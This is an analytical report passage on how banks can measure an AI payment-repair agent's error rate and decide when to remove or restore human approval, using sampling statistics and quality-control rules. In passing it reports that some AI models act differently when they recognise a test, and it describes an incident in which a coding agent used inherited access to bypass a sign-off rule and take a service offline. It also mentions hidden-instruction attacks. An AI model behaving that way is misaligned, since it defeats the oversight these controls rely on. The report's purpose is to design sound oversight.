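Often it does, at least in part. A bank may give an agent its easiest work, correct many of the agent's mistakes before they take effect and hear about others only months later. The payment-repair agent could complete 10,000 actions without a recorded error while getting as many as 1 in 67 hard cases wrong. A bank can detect much of this problem with separate records, planted errors and random checks, but it can't use them to learn how fraudsters will respond once people stop approving payments.

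### The sceptics' argument

An agent's clean record may reflect which cases it gets. *How Retail Banks Can Put Agentic AI to Work*, from the consulting firm Boston Consulting Group, describes a credit-card process in which agents free staff to focus on discrepancies, exceptions and higher-risk cases. If staff keep those cases, the agent's record will contain few of them. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in companies, points out that a rule for sending cases to human reviewers selects them deliberately, not at random, so they may be systematically harder than the rest. If the agent then succeeds on 99.9% of the remaining cases, that may only show that the rule is good at removing difficult ones.

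Reviewers also fix mistakes before they do harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls this review a backstop and attributes the wide adoption of coding assistants, which are still unreliable, to it. Suppose the payment-repair agent gets 4 of its 200 daily repairs wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. On average, 1.6 wrong payments a day leave the bank, an error rate of 0.8%. If the bank stops requiring approval, the rate rises to 2% even though the agent hasn't changed.

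Patrick Hall, chief AI officer at the George Washington University School of Business, warns in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* that some errors get past reviewers. The bank then records these errors as successes. Deloitte's *AI workforce transformation* describes a hypothetical bank whose loan reviewers stop judging unusual cases for themselves while the agent's accuracy figures stay steady. Other errors are discovered late. According to *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), reliably establishing that a transaction was fraudulent takes weeks to months, and investigators have time to look into only some cases.

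Finally, fraudsters can change their methods before a bank discovers its mistakes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the time between a decision and the discovery of whether it was right the "blind period". Fraudsters exploit this period by adopting new methods while keeping their transactions statistically similar to legitimate ones. The paper covers risk decisions in general, not what happens when a bank drops human approval. But if human approval deters fraud, the agent earned its record with that protection and would lose it when the bank drops approval.

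The first part of the argument doesn't apply to every bank. BCG's *The Agent Is the Easy Part* advises banks to save money by keeping routine work away from the language model. If a bank followed this advice, its agent would get unusually difficult cases, and the agent's record could understate how well it handles ordinary ones. A bank therefore needs to know what mix of cases an agent handled before it can interpret the error rate.

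The simple remedy for the second part is to judge the agent's original proposals instead of the payments that finally leave the bank. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes agents for scientific computing, sets a similar test. It requires evidence that an agent can reliably carry out a class of actions, such as resubmitting a job after fixing it, without human correction before the agent may do so unattended. People still approve every job submission.

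### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named the problem of judging a decision-maker when earlier decisions determined which cases have a recorded outcome, or label. In its main example, bail, a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases that person. If an algorithm would have released someone whom the judge jailed, nobody can tell whether that would have been right.

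Leaving out the jailed defendants doesn't solve the problem, because judges don't jail people at random. It also isn't safe to assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar files, because the judge may have noticed something in court that isn't in the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only a range of possible results unless it assumes that the recorded information accounts for which outcomes are missing. A bank has the same problem if a reviewer holds a payment because the client's treasurer sounded nervous on the phone. In the bank's data, that payment may look identical to one the reviewer released.

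Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others:

1. Take the cases of the most lenient judge, who released the most people and so produced the most outcomes.
2. Let the algorithm jail the riskiest of those released defendants until its release rate matches a stricter judge's.
3. Compare how often the people each of them released failed to return.

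The comparison is fair if the judges received similar cases. But it can only test an algorithm that is at least as strict as the most lenient judge. A bank could not use it to find out what would happen if an agent released payments that every reviewer would have held.

As long as people approve every action, selective labels are a smaller problem for the payment-repair agent than for a bail algorithm. The agent proposes a repair for all 200 payments, and a reviewer judges each one. Information is missing when staff handle a case themselves, because the agent makes no proposal. It may also be missing when staff cancel a suspicious payment, because the bank might never learn whether the payment was genuine.

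### What lenders never learn

Banks have long had the same problem in lending. A lender finds out whether accepted applicants repay, but the creditworthiness of rejected applicants "will never be known", as Hand and Henley (1993) put it in *Can reject inference ever work?*. Reject inference estimates whether those applicants would have repaid. Lenders want these estimates because, as Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reject inference methods in credit scoring*, a credit-scoring model learns only from accepted applicants but has to score everyone who applies.

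The group with no recorded outcomes can be large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) analyses 390,644 loan applications from 2012 to LendingClub, an online lender, which issued 53,367 loans and rejected the rest. About 46% of the applications came from people with credit scores below 660, and none of them received a loan. A model can still predict how these applicants would have repaid, but the data contain no repayments from them to test the prediction against.

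*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) shows that testing a scoring model only on accepted borrowers makes it look better than it is, because those borrowers were the ones who seemed least risky. The researchers could check this because their data, unusually, included loans that a lender had approved at random. Reject inference, which estimates how rejected applicants would have repaid, had only "modest potential" to improve the model. Correcting the test helped more, and the results suggest that a lender could raise profit by about 8% by using the corrected test to decide how many applicants to accept.

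*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) is more pessimistic. It re-examines data from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, 169 of whom defaulted, and concludes that the bias that reject inference is meant to correct can't be identified from the data. It also cites a 2026 study by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that repeatedly retraining a model with reject inference can raise its accuracy while its recall, the share of target cases it finds, collapses.

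The same limit applies to an agent that repairs only missing bank codes. No statistical adjustment can show how well it would recognise a forged invoice, so the bank has to test it on some. Such a test is cheaper for a payments team than for a lender, which can learn about rejected applicants directly only by lending to people it expects to default. The payments team can have a person check the agent's proposed repair before any money moves.

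### Splitting the 50-day record

After 50 working days, the payment-repair agent has 10,000 clean actions, 9,800 routine and 200 hard. The zero-error rule divides three by the number of clean actions to give the highest error rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence.

| Record | Clean actions | Limit if reviewers notice every error | Limit if they notice 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases together | 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.05% |
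| Routine cases | 9,800 | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| Hard cases | 200 | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Future work with 10% hard cases | Calculated from the two separate limits | 0.18% | 0.30% |

The pooled limit of 0.03% applies only to the present mix, in which 2% of cases are hard. That mix could change if the bank took on clients in a new country, or if simpler software took over the missing bank codes. With 10% hard cases, the combined limit is

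0.9 × 0.031% + 0.1 × 1.5% = 0.18%,

which is six times the pooled figure. At 200 payments a day, the agent would have 20 hard cases. If its error rate on them really were 1.5%, they would cost the bank an average of $6,000 a day.

The sum is conservative because it assumes that the agent is as bad as the evidence allows on both kinds of work at once. Such an agent would have only a 0.25% chance (5% × 5%) of producing this clean record. A more exact calculation uses the worst combination of error rates that still has a 5% chance of producing it, which is zero on routine cases and 1.5% on hard ones. This gives an error rate of 0.15% for the future mix, which is still five times the pooled figure.

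The last column allows for missed errors. If reviewers notice 60% of errors, an agent that gets 2.5% of hard cases wrong will have a recorded error rate of 1.5%. So the bank must divide each limit by 0.6. Using one detection rate for both kinds of work is generous, because mistakes on hard cases are probably harder to notice. If reviewers caught only 14% of them, about the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's experiment, the limit for hard cases would be about 11%.

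### Separate records and extra hard cases

Keeping separate records stops thousands of successes on easy cases from hiding a few failures on hard ones. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), proposes a standard document setting out what each agent may do, under which conditions and on what evidence. Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC. The draft reports different measures separately and sets minimum results before testing. An agent that fails a safety minimum doesn't get a profile, even if its average performance is high.

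The bank must still decide which cases are hard, and it should do so before it knows how the agent performed. Otherwise, staff who want to give the agent more autonomy could remove an error from its routine record by calling the case hard. Some hard cases also look routine. A payment with a convincing forged account number will count as an easy success until somebody discovers the fraud.

A bank may also need to separate cases by value. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, studied how much evidence a fraud team needs before it lets software approve or block transactions alone. Among the payments that the software approved in one set of card data, fraud's share of the total value was about three times its share of the number of payments. In a set of cryptocurrency transactions, fraud's share of the value was much smaller than its share of the number. A low error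 count can therefore come with large or small losses.

Keeping separate records doesn't provide more evidence about hard cases, but a bank can get more by oversampling them, which means reviewing them more often than their share of the work. Suppose a bank handles 200 payments a day, four of them hard cases, and can review 20. If it chooses payments at random, it will review one hard case every two and a half days on average. If it reviews all four hard cases and 16 routine ones each day, it will review ten times as many hard cases.

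The bank must then correct for the way it chose the cases. Hard cases make up 20% of these reviews but only 2% of the work, so a simple average would give them ten times too much weight. To estimate the overall error rate, the bank should multiply the error rate on hard cases by 0.02 and the rate on routine cases by 0.98, and add the results. Weighting can't help with a kind of case the agent has never seen. Similarly, Kozodoi and colleagues point out that giving some accepted borrowers more weight doesn't add anyone from the groups a lender always rejects.

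### Planted errors and test cases

Besides testing the agent with invented payments, a bank can test its reviewers. Hsu and colleagues recommend adding proposals with significant mistakes to the approval queue and blocking them before they can take effect. They warn that if people approve an agent's proposals as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the bank's policy states.

Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted by American Banker, suggests sharing the results anonymously with the whole team. He also recommends checking earlier work for real errors that reviewers missed and working out why.

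A small trial gives only a rough detection rate. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 45% to 74%. At 45%, the upper limit on the agent's error rate on hard cases, based on 200 clean ones, would be 3.3% instead of 2.5%.

The measurement also depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. Forging an invoice that would fool an experienced employee takes much more work than mistyping an account number, so a bank may plant too few forged invoices. Its reviewers would then seem better at catching errors than they are, and the bank would underestimate the agent's error rate.

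Hsu and colleagues would test the agent itself on a mix of routine work, difficult work and cases near or beyond its limits. The payment-repair agent might receive outdated account details, conflicting instructions or a message with hidden commands. It might also receive a payment above its authority, in which case it should stop and ask. The bank should record which situations it didn't test. Some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test, so the invented payments should look like ordinary work.

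### What shadow mode can measure

Shadow mode keeps reviewers' corrections out of the record and lets the bank run the agent on every payment, including those staff would normally handle themselves. This removes most of the bias toward easy cases, but the bank still needs to know the right answer to each case.

D'Amour (2025) describes this difficulty in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, drawing on his work for a company that was exploring automated microlending. When the software would have refused a loan that the human loan officers approved, he could check its judgment against whether the borrower repaid, but when it would have approved a loan the officers refused, there was no repayment record to check. The more cases of this second kind there are, the less precisely anyone can measure the software's performance.

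Suppose the payment-repair agent runs in shadow mode on 1,000 hard cases. Staff cancel 200 as suspected fraud, and the agent would have released 50 of those. If the bank never learns which of those 50 were genuine, the agent's error rate could be anywhere from 0 to 5%, even if it handled the other 950 cases perfectly. A longer trial with the same proportions would not narrow that range. The bank would do better to investigate the 50, for example by calling each client on a known phone number.

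D'Amour was commenting on a study by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who show that a randomised trial can measure how much AI advice changes the quality of people's decisions. A bank could randomly divide payments between staff who see the agent's proposal and staff who don't. It could then tell whether the proposals help, but it could only estimate a range for how well the agent would perform alone. That range would be narrower than if the bank compared the agent with either group of staff separately.

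Replaying old cases is cheaper than running an agent alongside staff. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) did this with company purchasing records, using the earliest 80% of cases to train a simulated agent and the latest 20% to test it. At one setting, 42.3% of the test cases never met the rule for escalating to a person. But the agent completed only 16.1% of cases without escalating or departing from the recorded action. Some of those departures may not have been errors, since the original staff could have been wrong. Still, a bank that counted every case without an escalation as a success could greatly overrate its agent.

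### Waiting for late errors

Some errors appear only when a customer complains, so the bank should leave recent actions out of the record until complaints have had time to arrive. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured this delay in a real fraud-detection system. Only 1% of the cards that fraudsters used were blocked within an hour of the first fraudulent payment, and 30% within a day. Most were blocked within a week to ten days.

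Errors in business payments may take longer to appear, because a supplier might not notice missing money until an invoice is overdue. If errors can take up to 30 working days to appear, only the first 20 days of the payment-repair agent's 50-day record are complete. That leaves 4,000 clean actions, including 80 hard cases. The upper limit on the agent's error rate rises to 0.075% overall and to about 3.7% for hard cases. Allowing for errors that nobody reports would raise both limits further.

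Waiting gives the bank an accurate error rate if every error is eventually discovered. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that an error rate is merely out of date if the delay doesn't depend on the model's decision or the true outcome. The rate is biased if either affects which outcomes the bank sees. For example, a customer who receives too much money may never complain, so waiting longer may not reveal the error.

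Delayed results can also leave a bank with too little evidence to automate anything. In Deng's tests on card payments, with random checks on 10% of transactions, there was enough evidence to authorise automation 25.4% of the time when results were immediate, but only 2.9% of the time when they were delayed by seven hours. The test period was only 24 hours, so a bank that runs an agent for months would lose a smaller share of its evidence to the same delay.

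### What a retained sample adds

Unit21, which sells software to financial-crime teams, recommends that people keep checking a random sample of the alerts an agent closes alone. It also limits such closures to defined, low-risk types and tests the agent on past alerts first. Unit21 is describing its own product, so its account is not evidence of how well the checks work.

Deng tested how large the sample should be, using public records of online payments and simulated checks. The software could approve a group of transactions only if random checks showed that its error rate was low enough, and people handled the rest.

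| Share of transactions checked at random | Total share that people reviewed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

At a 5% check rate, the software had too little evidence and left more work to people. Above 10%, the checks took more time than they saved. The best rate was higher for the two other datasets, so 10% isn't a general rule.

In one example from the online-payment data, 6,643 earlier checks had found 85 errors, which put the upper limit on the error rate at 1.91%, just below the permitted 2%. The software therefore approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 transactions, while people decided 490 and checked another 308 at random. Of the automatic approvals, 1.48% later proved fraudulent. In the simulation, every check was assumed to reveal the truth, so the result is little evidence of how well the method works when reviewers miss errors.

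For the payment-repair agent, a 10% sample, or 20 payments a day, would include only about 100 hard cases a year. At that rate, it would take 90 years to show that the agent meets the break-even rate of 1 in 3,000. The sample is more useful for finding hard cases that the bank has mistaken for routine ones. If 1% of the supposedly routine payments were really hard, the sample would include one of these about every five working days.

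A reviewer who only glances at the agent's answer may still miss the problem. The bank could ask staff to repair the sampled payments without seeing what the agent did, then compare their answers with the agent's. This costs more per payment, but it keeps the human check independent, as in shadow mode, even after the agent has started acting alone.

### When fraudsters change their methods

Even a large random sample only describes the past. Deng proves that past checks can't guarantee a limit on the current error rate unless the bank assumes something about how quickly that rate can change. Today's unchecked payments could all be right or all be wrong, and the earlier record would look the same in both cases.

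His solution is to add an allowance for change:

limit from past checks + largest daily increase × average age of the checks.

Suppose the bank has checked 1,000 routine repairs and found no errors, which gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the error rate. The bank also assumes that new fraud methods could raise the rate by at most 0.05 percentage points a day. If the checks are 30 days old on average, the limit becomes 1.8%, which is below the 2.2% break-even rate for routine repairs. If they are 40 days old, it becomes 2.3%, and the bank should keep approving each repair.

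Even a small allowance for a rising error rate can rule out most automation. When Deng assumed no change, the software approved or blocked 84.4% of the online payments on its own. When he allowed the error rate to rise each day by 2.5% of the permitted maximum, this fell to 5.4%. But in simulations where the bank allowed for only half of the true change, the method wrongly authorised automation in up to 61% of trials.

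The bank has to choose the allowance before it sees the results, and its past data may not help much. Deng tried to estimate a useful value from earlier periods but found the records too sparse. If the allowance is 0.05 points a day and the checks are 44 days old on average, the allowance uses up the whole 2.2% limit, and no number of clean repairs can justify dropping approval.

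## When should human approval come back after errors or incidents?

Software should bring human approval back at once after a severe error, or when the agent's error rate passes a limit the bank set in advance. Only a person should remove it again. Both triggers depend on the bank noticing the errors, which can take weeks. If the payment-repair agent's error rate rises to 1% while people review a random 5% of its work, they will take 10 working days on average to find the first error, and by then the agent will have made about 20 errors.

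### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

Factories have long had a rule that both removes inspection and restores it. Harold Dodge, a pioneer of statistical quality control, published it in 1943 for goods that come off a production line one after another. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes its two steps:

1. Inspect every item until i in a row have no defect.
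2. From then on, inspect only a fraction f of the items, chosen without bias. At the first defect, return to step 1.

At step 1, a human approves every action an AI agent takes, and at step 2, a human approves only a sample of them. Moving to step 2 is called a promotion, and returning to step 1 is called a reversion.

Suppose every item has the same chance p of a defect. Step 1 then lasts (1 − (1 − p)^i) ÷ (p × (1 − p)^i) items on average, and step 2 lasts 1 ÷ (f × p) items. Since people inspect everything in step 1 and a fraction f in step 2, over many rounds

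average share inspected = f ÷ (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)^i).

The term (1 − p)^i is the chance of i clean items in a row. For a very good agent it is close to 1, so people review little more than the fraction f. For a bad agent it is close to 0, so they review almost everything.

The table applies the plan to the payment-repair agent, with i = 500, f = 5% and reviewers who notice and correct every error in the work they review.

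| Agent's error rate | Average share reviewed | Average time in full review | Average time in sampling | Wrong payments leaving the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 3 days | 100 days | 0.2 a day |
| 0.5% | 39% | 11 days | 20 days | 0.6 a day |
| 1% | 89% | 76 days | 10 days | 0.2 a day |
| 2% | 99.9% | 24 years | 5 days | Almost none |

The most wrong payments get through when the agent's error rate is about 0.5%, because such an agent still passes the test often enough to spend long periods with little review. As long as the error rate stays constant, no more than about 0.3% of payments leave the bank wrong on average, whatever that rate is.

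These are long-run averages. In simulations with error rates from 0.5% to 5%, Mayureesawan found the formula very accurate for runs of 2,000 items or more, which is ten days' work for the payment-repair agent. But an agent with an error rate of 0.1% would take about 103 days to complete both steps once, so a bank could watch it for months and see only one step.

The 0.3% limit no longer holds if reviewers miss errors. If they caught only 60% of the errors in the payments they checked, and the true error rate were 1%, they would review only 52% of payments. About 1.4 wrong payments would then leave the bank each day, compared with 0.2 if reviewers caught every error. If the error rate rose to 5%, the bank would review nearly every payment and still release four wrong ones a day.

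For routine repairs, i = 500 is too strict. At an error rate of 1%, people would review 89% of payments, even though each $4 review by a perfect reviewer would prevent an average loss of only $3. With i = 135, the number of clean cases that rules out the 2.2% break-even rate, people would review 17% of payments at an error rate of 1% and 98% at 5%. For hard cases, review costs so little compared with an error that the bank should stay in step 1.

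### When the error rate doesn't stay constant

Dodge assumed what statisticians call a state of control. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define it as every item having the same chance of a defect, independently of the others. Neither condition holds when an agent meets a new file format or a new type of fraud.

*A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (Lieberman, 1953) proves that the plan still limits the share of bad items without assuming a constant error rate, but the limit is higher. Hryniewicz gives the new limit as (1 − f) ÷ (1 + i × f). With i = 500 and f = 5%, this is 3.7%, about 12 times the limit for a constant error rate.

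Hryniewicz reports that this worst case was described in 1965 as an "evil demon" who tries to outsmart the inspector. The demon makes every payment correctly during full review and every payment wrongly during sampling. On average, 19 wrong payments get through before a sampled check finds the 20th. The demon then makes 500 correct payments, so the bank sends 19 wrong payments out of every 520. Fraudsters are less powerful than the demon, but they also have a reason to wait until people stop approving payments.

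### Changing the rule for going back

Hryniewicz considers the plan's weakest point to be its return to full inspection after a single defect, because frequent switching disrupts the work. One of two changes that Dodge and Torrey proposed in 1951 continues sampling after a defect and returns to full inspection only if a second appears within a set number of items. This allows for an occasional mistake, but if the payment-repair agent's error rate had risen to 1%, waiting for sampling to find a second error would double the average delay to about 20 days and the errors made in that time to about 40.

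The other change is to check the next four items after a defect. If any of them is also defective, full inspection returns immediately. This suits software, which can repeat one mistake across a whole queue. If the agent misread every bank code in a client's file, four more checks would reveal it within minutes.

In one of Derman and colleagues' versions of the plan, the inspector checks one item from each group. If it is defective, the inspector checks the rest of the group and returns to full inspection. With a 5% sample, each group would contain 20 payments, so finding a wrong one would lead to 19 more checks, costing $76. The bank would benefit most if it held each group until the sampled payment passed, because checking afterwards can't stop the money from leaving.

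Under Dodge's plan, an agent with a 1% error rate eventually gets 500 payments in a row right by luck and returns to sampling without having improved. Hryniewicz describes a 1975 alternative by Belyaev that makes this return harder, because each error during full inspection adds another i items to the number still to be checked. With i = 500, an agent that gets more than 1 payment in 500 wrong adds to that number faster than checking reduces it, so in the long run the agent stays under full review.

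### ISO's asymmetric switching rules

*Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO 2859-1, third edition, 2026) contains the International Organization for Standardization's rules for inspecting batches of items. Stricter inspection is an "automatic protection" if quality gets worse. Lighter inspection is an incentive for consistently good quality, but the authority responsible for the inspections decides whether to grant it.

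SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives the thresholds:

| Current inspection | Change to | When |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Tightened | Inspectors reject 2 batches out of 5 or fewer in a row |
| Tightened | Normal | Inspectors accept 5 batches in a row |
| Normal | Reduced | A running score of good results reaches 30 |
| Reduced | Normal | Inspectors reject 1 batch |
| Tightened | No further sampling | Inspectors reject 5 batches |

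A supplier earns reduced inspection through a run of good batches and loses it after one bad batch. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025), the final draft of the new edition, adds that sampling stops after repeated failures and resumes only once the supplier has improved the process.

Under the draft, the schemes can apply to records and administrative procedures as well as goods. A bank could treat each day's 200 repairs as a batch, although the standard's tables would not show how much a wrong payment costs. ISO also calls for separate inspection of each production process, which for a bank would mean a separate record for each action class.

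### How long the bank takes to notice

A switching rule can't restore human approval until someone finds an error. With a 5% retained sample, people review 10 of the agent's 200 daily payments. At an error rate of 1%, those 10 contain an average of 0.1 errors, so reviewers who notice every error take 10 days on average to find the first. If they notice 60% of errors, it takes about 17 days.

| New error rate | Errors a day | Average delay, all errors noticed | Average delay, 60% noticed |
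|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 20 days | 33 days |
| 1% | 2 | 10 days | 17 days |
| 5% | 10 | 2 days | 3 days |

A worse agent gives itself away sooner, but it also makes errors faster. The average number of errors by the time reviewers find one is therefore the same in every row:

1 ÷ (share sampled × detection rate).

That gives 20 errors if reviewers notice everything and 33 if they notice 60%. At $300 each, 33 routine errors cost about $10,000.

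The bank may wait much longer than average to find an error. Dodge chose the sample size by limiting the chance that a jump in the error rate goes unseen for N items. That chance is (1 − f × p)^N, where f is the share of items checked and p is the error rate. At an error rate of 1%, reviewers who check 5% of payments have a 5% chance of finding no errors in 30 working days, during which the agent makes about 60. If they catch only 60% of the errors in the payments they check, the same risk extends to 50 days and 100 errors. Those reviewers would have to check half of all payments to have a 95% chance of finding an error within five days.

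Such a delay would be expensive for hard cases. Suppose the bank had stopped approving them and the agent's error rate on them rose to 5%, or one error every five days. Reviewers who checked 5% of these cases and caught 60% of the errors in them would take 167 days on average to find an error. By then the agent would have made 33 errors, costing about $667,000. If people had reviewed every hard case, they would have found an error after about eight days on average, and the agent would have made fewer than two by then.

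### Which events should bring approval back

Random sampling can be slow to reveal problems, so a bank needs other warnings too. The FSB's June draft and AWS's scheme each include a few, such as performance metrics and a minimum safety score. The responses in this table are suggestions for the payment-repair agent, not rules from a regulator.

| Trigger | Main weakness | First response |
|---|---|---|
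| One severe error | May be a freak event | Software restores approval for the action class at once |
| Error rate over a limit | Slow with a small sample | Software restores approval at once |
| Drift in inputs | Unusual payments may still be correct | Software sends the unfamiliar payments to people |
| Near misses | Depends on other controls catching them | Software enlarges the sample; people investigate |
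| Complaints | Late, and some customers never complain | People check similar payments |
| Incident at another firm using the same model | May not apply to this bank | People assess it by a fixed deadline |

A severe error justifies an automatic return to full human approval because the bank loses little if the return proves unnecessary. Going from a 5% sample to full approval costs an extra $760 a day. If people take five days to establish that the error was a freak event, the bank has spent an extra $3,800, less than a fifth of the cost of one hard-case error. The bank must define "severe" in advance, for example as any wrong account number on a payment above a set value.

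For routine errors, the bank could wait for more evidence. Suppose software restores human approval if reviewers find two errors in 200 payments sampled over 20 days. If reviewers detect 60% of errors, an agent with a true error rate of 0.1% would trigger the rule in less than 1% of such periods. An agent at the 2.2% break-even rate would trigger it in about 74% of them, and one with a 5% error rate in 98%. The rule keeps false alarms rare, but an agent at the break-even rate has roughly a one-in-four chance of working another month before approval is restored.

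Drift in inputs means that the agent's work has changed, whether or not the agent has made a mistake. The bank can count inputs on every payment without a reviewer, so it can get this warning much sooner. If the share of hard cases rose from 2% to 10%, the average number per day would rise from 4 to 20. An alarm set at 12 hard cases a day would go off on the first day of that rise about 98% of the time, and less than once in 1,000 days if nothing had changed. But a convincing forged invoice would not set it off, because the alarm would count only the cases that the bank's rules classify as hard.

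A near miss is an error that another control stops, such as an account number that fails an automated check. Near misses belong in the record even though they cost the bank nothing, because they can reveal a problem before the sample does. At an error rate of 1%, an automated check that covered every payment and caught a quarter of the agent's errors would catch one after two days on average. The record should also include any attempt by the agent to exceed its authority, even if software blocks it.

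If complaints take up to 30 working days to arrive, reviewers will often have found the error in their sample first. Complaints are still a useful backup because they can reveal a type of mistake that reviewers consistently miss. A complaint should therefore lead staff to check similar payments, including those that reviewers have already passed.

An incident at another firm may reveal a weakness that a bank's own agent shares, such as a way to make the model follow hidden instructions. Limiting what the agent can access, as US banks reportedly did after the July 2026 breach, may help more than approval, because a reviewer looking at one payment might never notice a security problem. If a bank can't tell within a day or so whether its agent has the same weakness, it should restore approval for the payments where an attack would cost the most. A model update can also be a reason to restore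 approval, because the bank's evidence may no longer apply to the agent it is running.

### Authority that shrinks when the evidence stops applying

One proposal would have software manage many of these triggers together. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, starts from a ceiling on the agent's authority, which a person or organisation sets. Below that ceiling, the software works out how much authority the current evidence supports. It goes through these steps when something changes:

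1. It identifies which evidence depended on the thing that changed.
2. It checks whether that evidence is still valid and whether it still applies to the present conditions.
3. It works out which claims about the agent the remaining evidence supports.
4. It applies the organisation's policy to those claims and reduces, keeps or restores the agent's authority.

The second step separates the question of whether a test is genuine and up to date from whether it is still relevant. A single trust score would combine the two. Shajari's example is a trading agent that passed its tests in calm markets. If prices start to swing violently, the tests remain valid but don't apply, so the software might lower the agent's trading limits or require human approval, even though the agent hasn't changed or made an error.

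The response also depends on severity. An organisation might only investigate after one minor oddity, reduce the agent's authority after repeated signs of a problem, or intervene after a single severe event. Some changes require no response. For instance, a lower account balance may make a trade impossible without casting doubt on the agent.

Shajari also deals with actions already in the queue. The software labels each action it approves with the version number of the agent's current authority. If that authority changes before the action takes effect, the numbers no longer match and a final check rejects the action. Without this check, the payment-repair agent could lose its authority at 10:00 while repairs approved at 9:55 still left the bank. The check has to come at the last point the bank controls, because the bank can't recall an instruction that another institution has already carried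 out.

The evidence for the scheme is limited. Shajari tested a prototype with a simulated broker and does not claim that the results apply to other fields or show that the scheme prevents harm. The software also responds only to changes that it can observe and that somebody has linked to the relevant evidence. If nobody recorded that the payment-repair agent's tests covered only certain countries, the agent's authority would not change when it encountered a client from a new country.

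The agent must not be able to bypass whatever mechanism decides to restore human approval. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed a rule that two people must sign off changes to live systems, and took an AWS service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. A bank runs the same risk if it restores the approval requirement in its policy but leaves the agent's old permissions in place.

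### Who may restore the agent's authority

Shajari's software can restore authority it has taken away if the new evidence and the organisation's policy support it. ISO leaves the decision to relax inspection to the responsible authority. Shajari also describes Zhang and Zhang's related framework, Earned Authority, which allows reductions in authority freely but requires specified evidence for any increase below a fixed ceiling.

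For payments, ISO's approach is safer. Bringing approval back by mistake costs $760 a day and is easy to correct, while removing it by mistake may go unnoticed for weeks. Any reviewer should therefore be able to bring approval back, but removing it should require at least two people. According to ISO's draft, the responsible authority can be the supplier, the customer or an independent body. In a bank, it should include somebody outside the payments team, because that team saves money when approval ends.

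That person needs to know what caused the errors and whether the correction worked. Staff can run the corrected agent on the payments it got wrong and on similar ones, then collect a new record under per-action approval. If nobody finds the cause, the old errors still count. Ending per-action approval automatically after 500 clean payments would rely on weak evidence, since 500 clean payments rule out only error rates above about 0.6%.

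The bank also has to handle the errors it hasn't found. If reviewers find one after 10 days, about 19 other faulty payments may already have gone out. Checking all 2,000 payments from that period would cost $8,000, more than those 19 routine errors would cost. It makes more sense to start with payments that share a feature with the faulty one. If the error involved one country's bank codes and 100 payments used them, checking those would cost $400.

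### Finding people to do the reviews

Bringing back full approval requires people who are available to do it. Suppose each $4 review takes four minutes. Reviewing all 200 daily payments would take more than 13 hours, or about two full-time reviewers, while reviewing a 5% sample would take 40 minutes. Most of the saving from promoting the agent comes from moving those reviewers to other jobs, so the bank has good reason to move them.

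If only one of the two reviewers is still available when human approval returns, about 100 payments a day will go unreviewed. If the bank takes two weeks to find and train a second person, 1,000 payments will be waiting by then. The bank can delay them, release them unchecked or ask the remaining reviewer to work twice as fast. A reviewer working at that speed would probably catch a smaller share of errors, at a time when the agent is making more of them. The kill switches that some banks are reviewing would stop the agent, but staff would then have to repair the payments themselves, which may take longer than approving them.

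The people brought back to approve an agent's actions may also be out of practice. Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents involving AI agents and found cases in which supervision lapsed while the system was still performing well. They also cite earlier research showing that the better an automated system performs, the less prepared people are to take over. The incidents come from public databases, so they don't establish how often supervision lapses, and few are likely to involve work like that of a bank's payments desk.

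A bank can keep some of this capacity at modest cost. It could rotate the retained sample among four people, so that each reviews about 50 payments a month, and plant errors in it to measure what share the reviewers catch. It could also bring back full approval for one day each quarter, which would add about $3,000 a year to review costs and show whether the bank can still find enough reviewers.

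A bank can also limit how much approval returns. Wang and colleagues argue that users need controls between full delegation and full manual work. For the payment-repair agent, increasing the sample from 5% to 25% would take a little over three hours a day. At an error rate of 1%, perfect reviewers would then find the first error after two days instead of ten. If the problem affects only changes to account numbers, the agent can keep filling in bank codes without approval.

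A fault in a model that several agents share is harder to plan for. If ten agents with similar workloads lost their authority on the same morning, the bank would need about 19 reviewers working seven hours a day. The bank is unlikely to keep that many in reserve, so it should decide beforehand which payments to review first. Hard cases should come first, since all 40 would take less than three hours.

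## How much of the record survives a model update?

Nobody has a tested formula for how much of an agent's record should carry over to a new model. For routine repairs the bank barely needs one, because one day of error-free work is enough to show again that the payment-repair agent's error rate is below the 2.2% break-even rate. For hard cases, suppliers release new models much faster than the agent can build a record, so the bank should keep approving each repair whichever version is running. The decision to keep or reset the record matters most for error limits in between, such as 1 in 1,000 actions, where starting again means 15 working days of full review.

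### What the record describes

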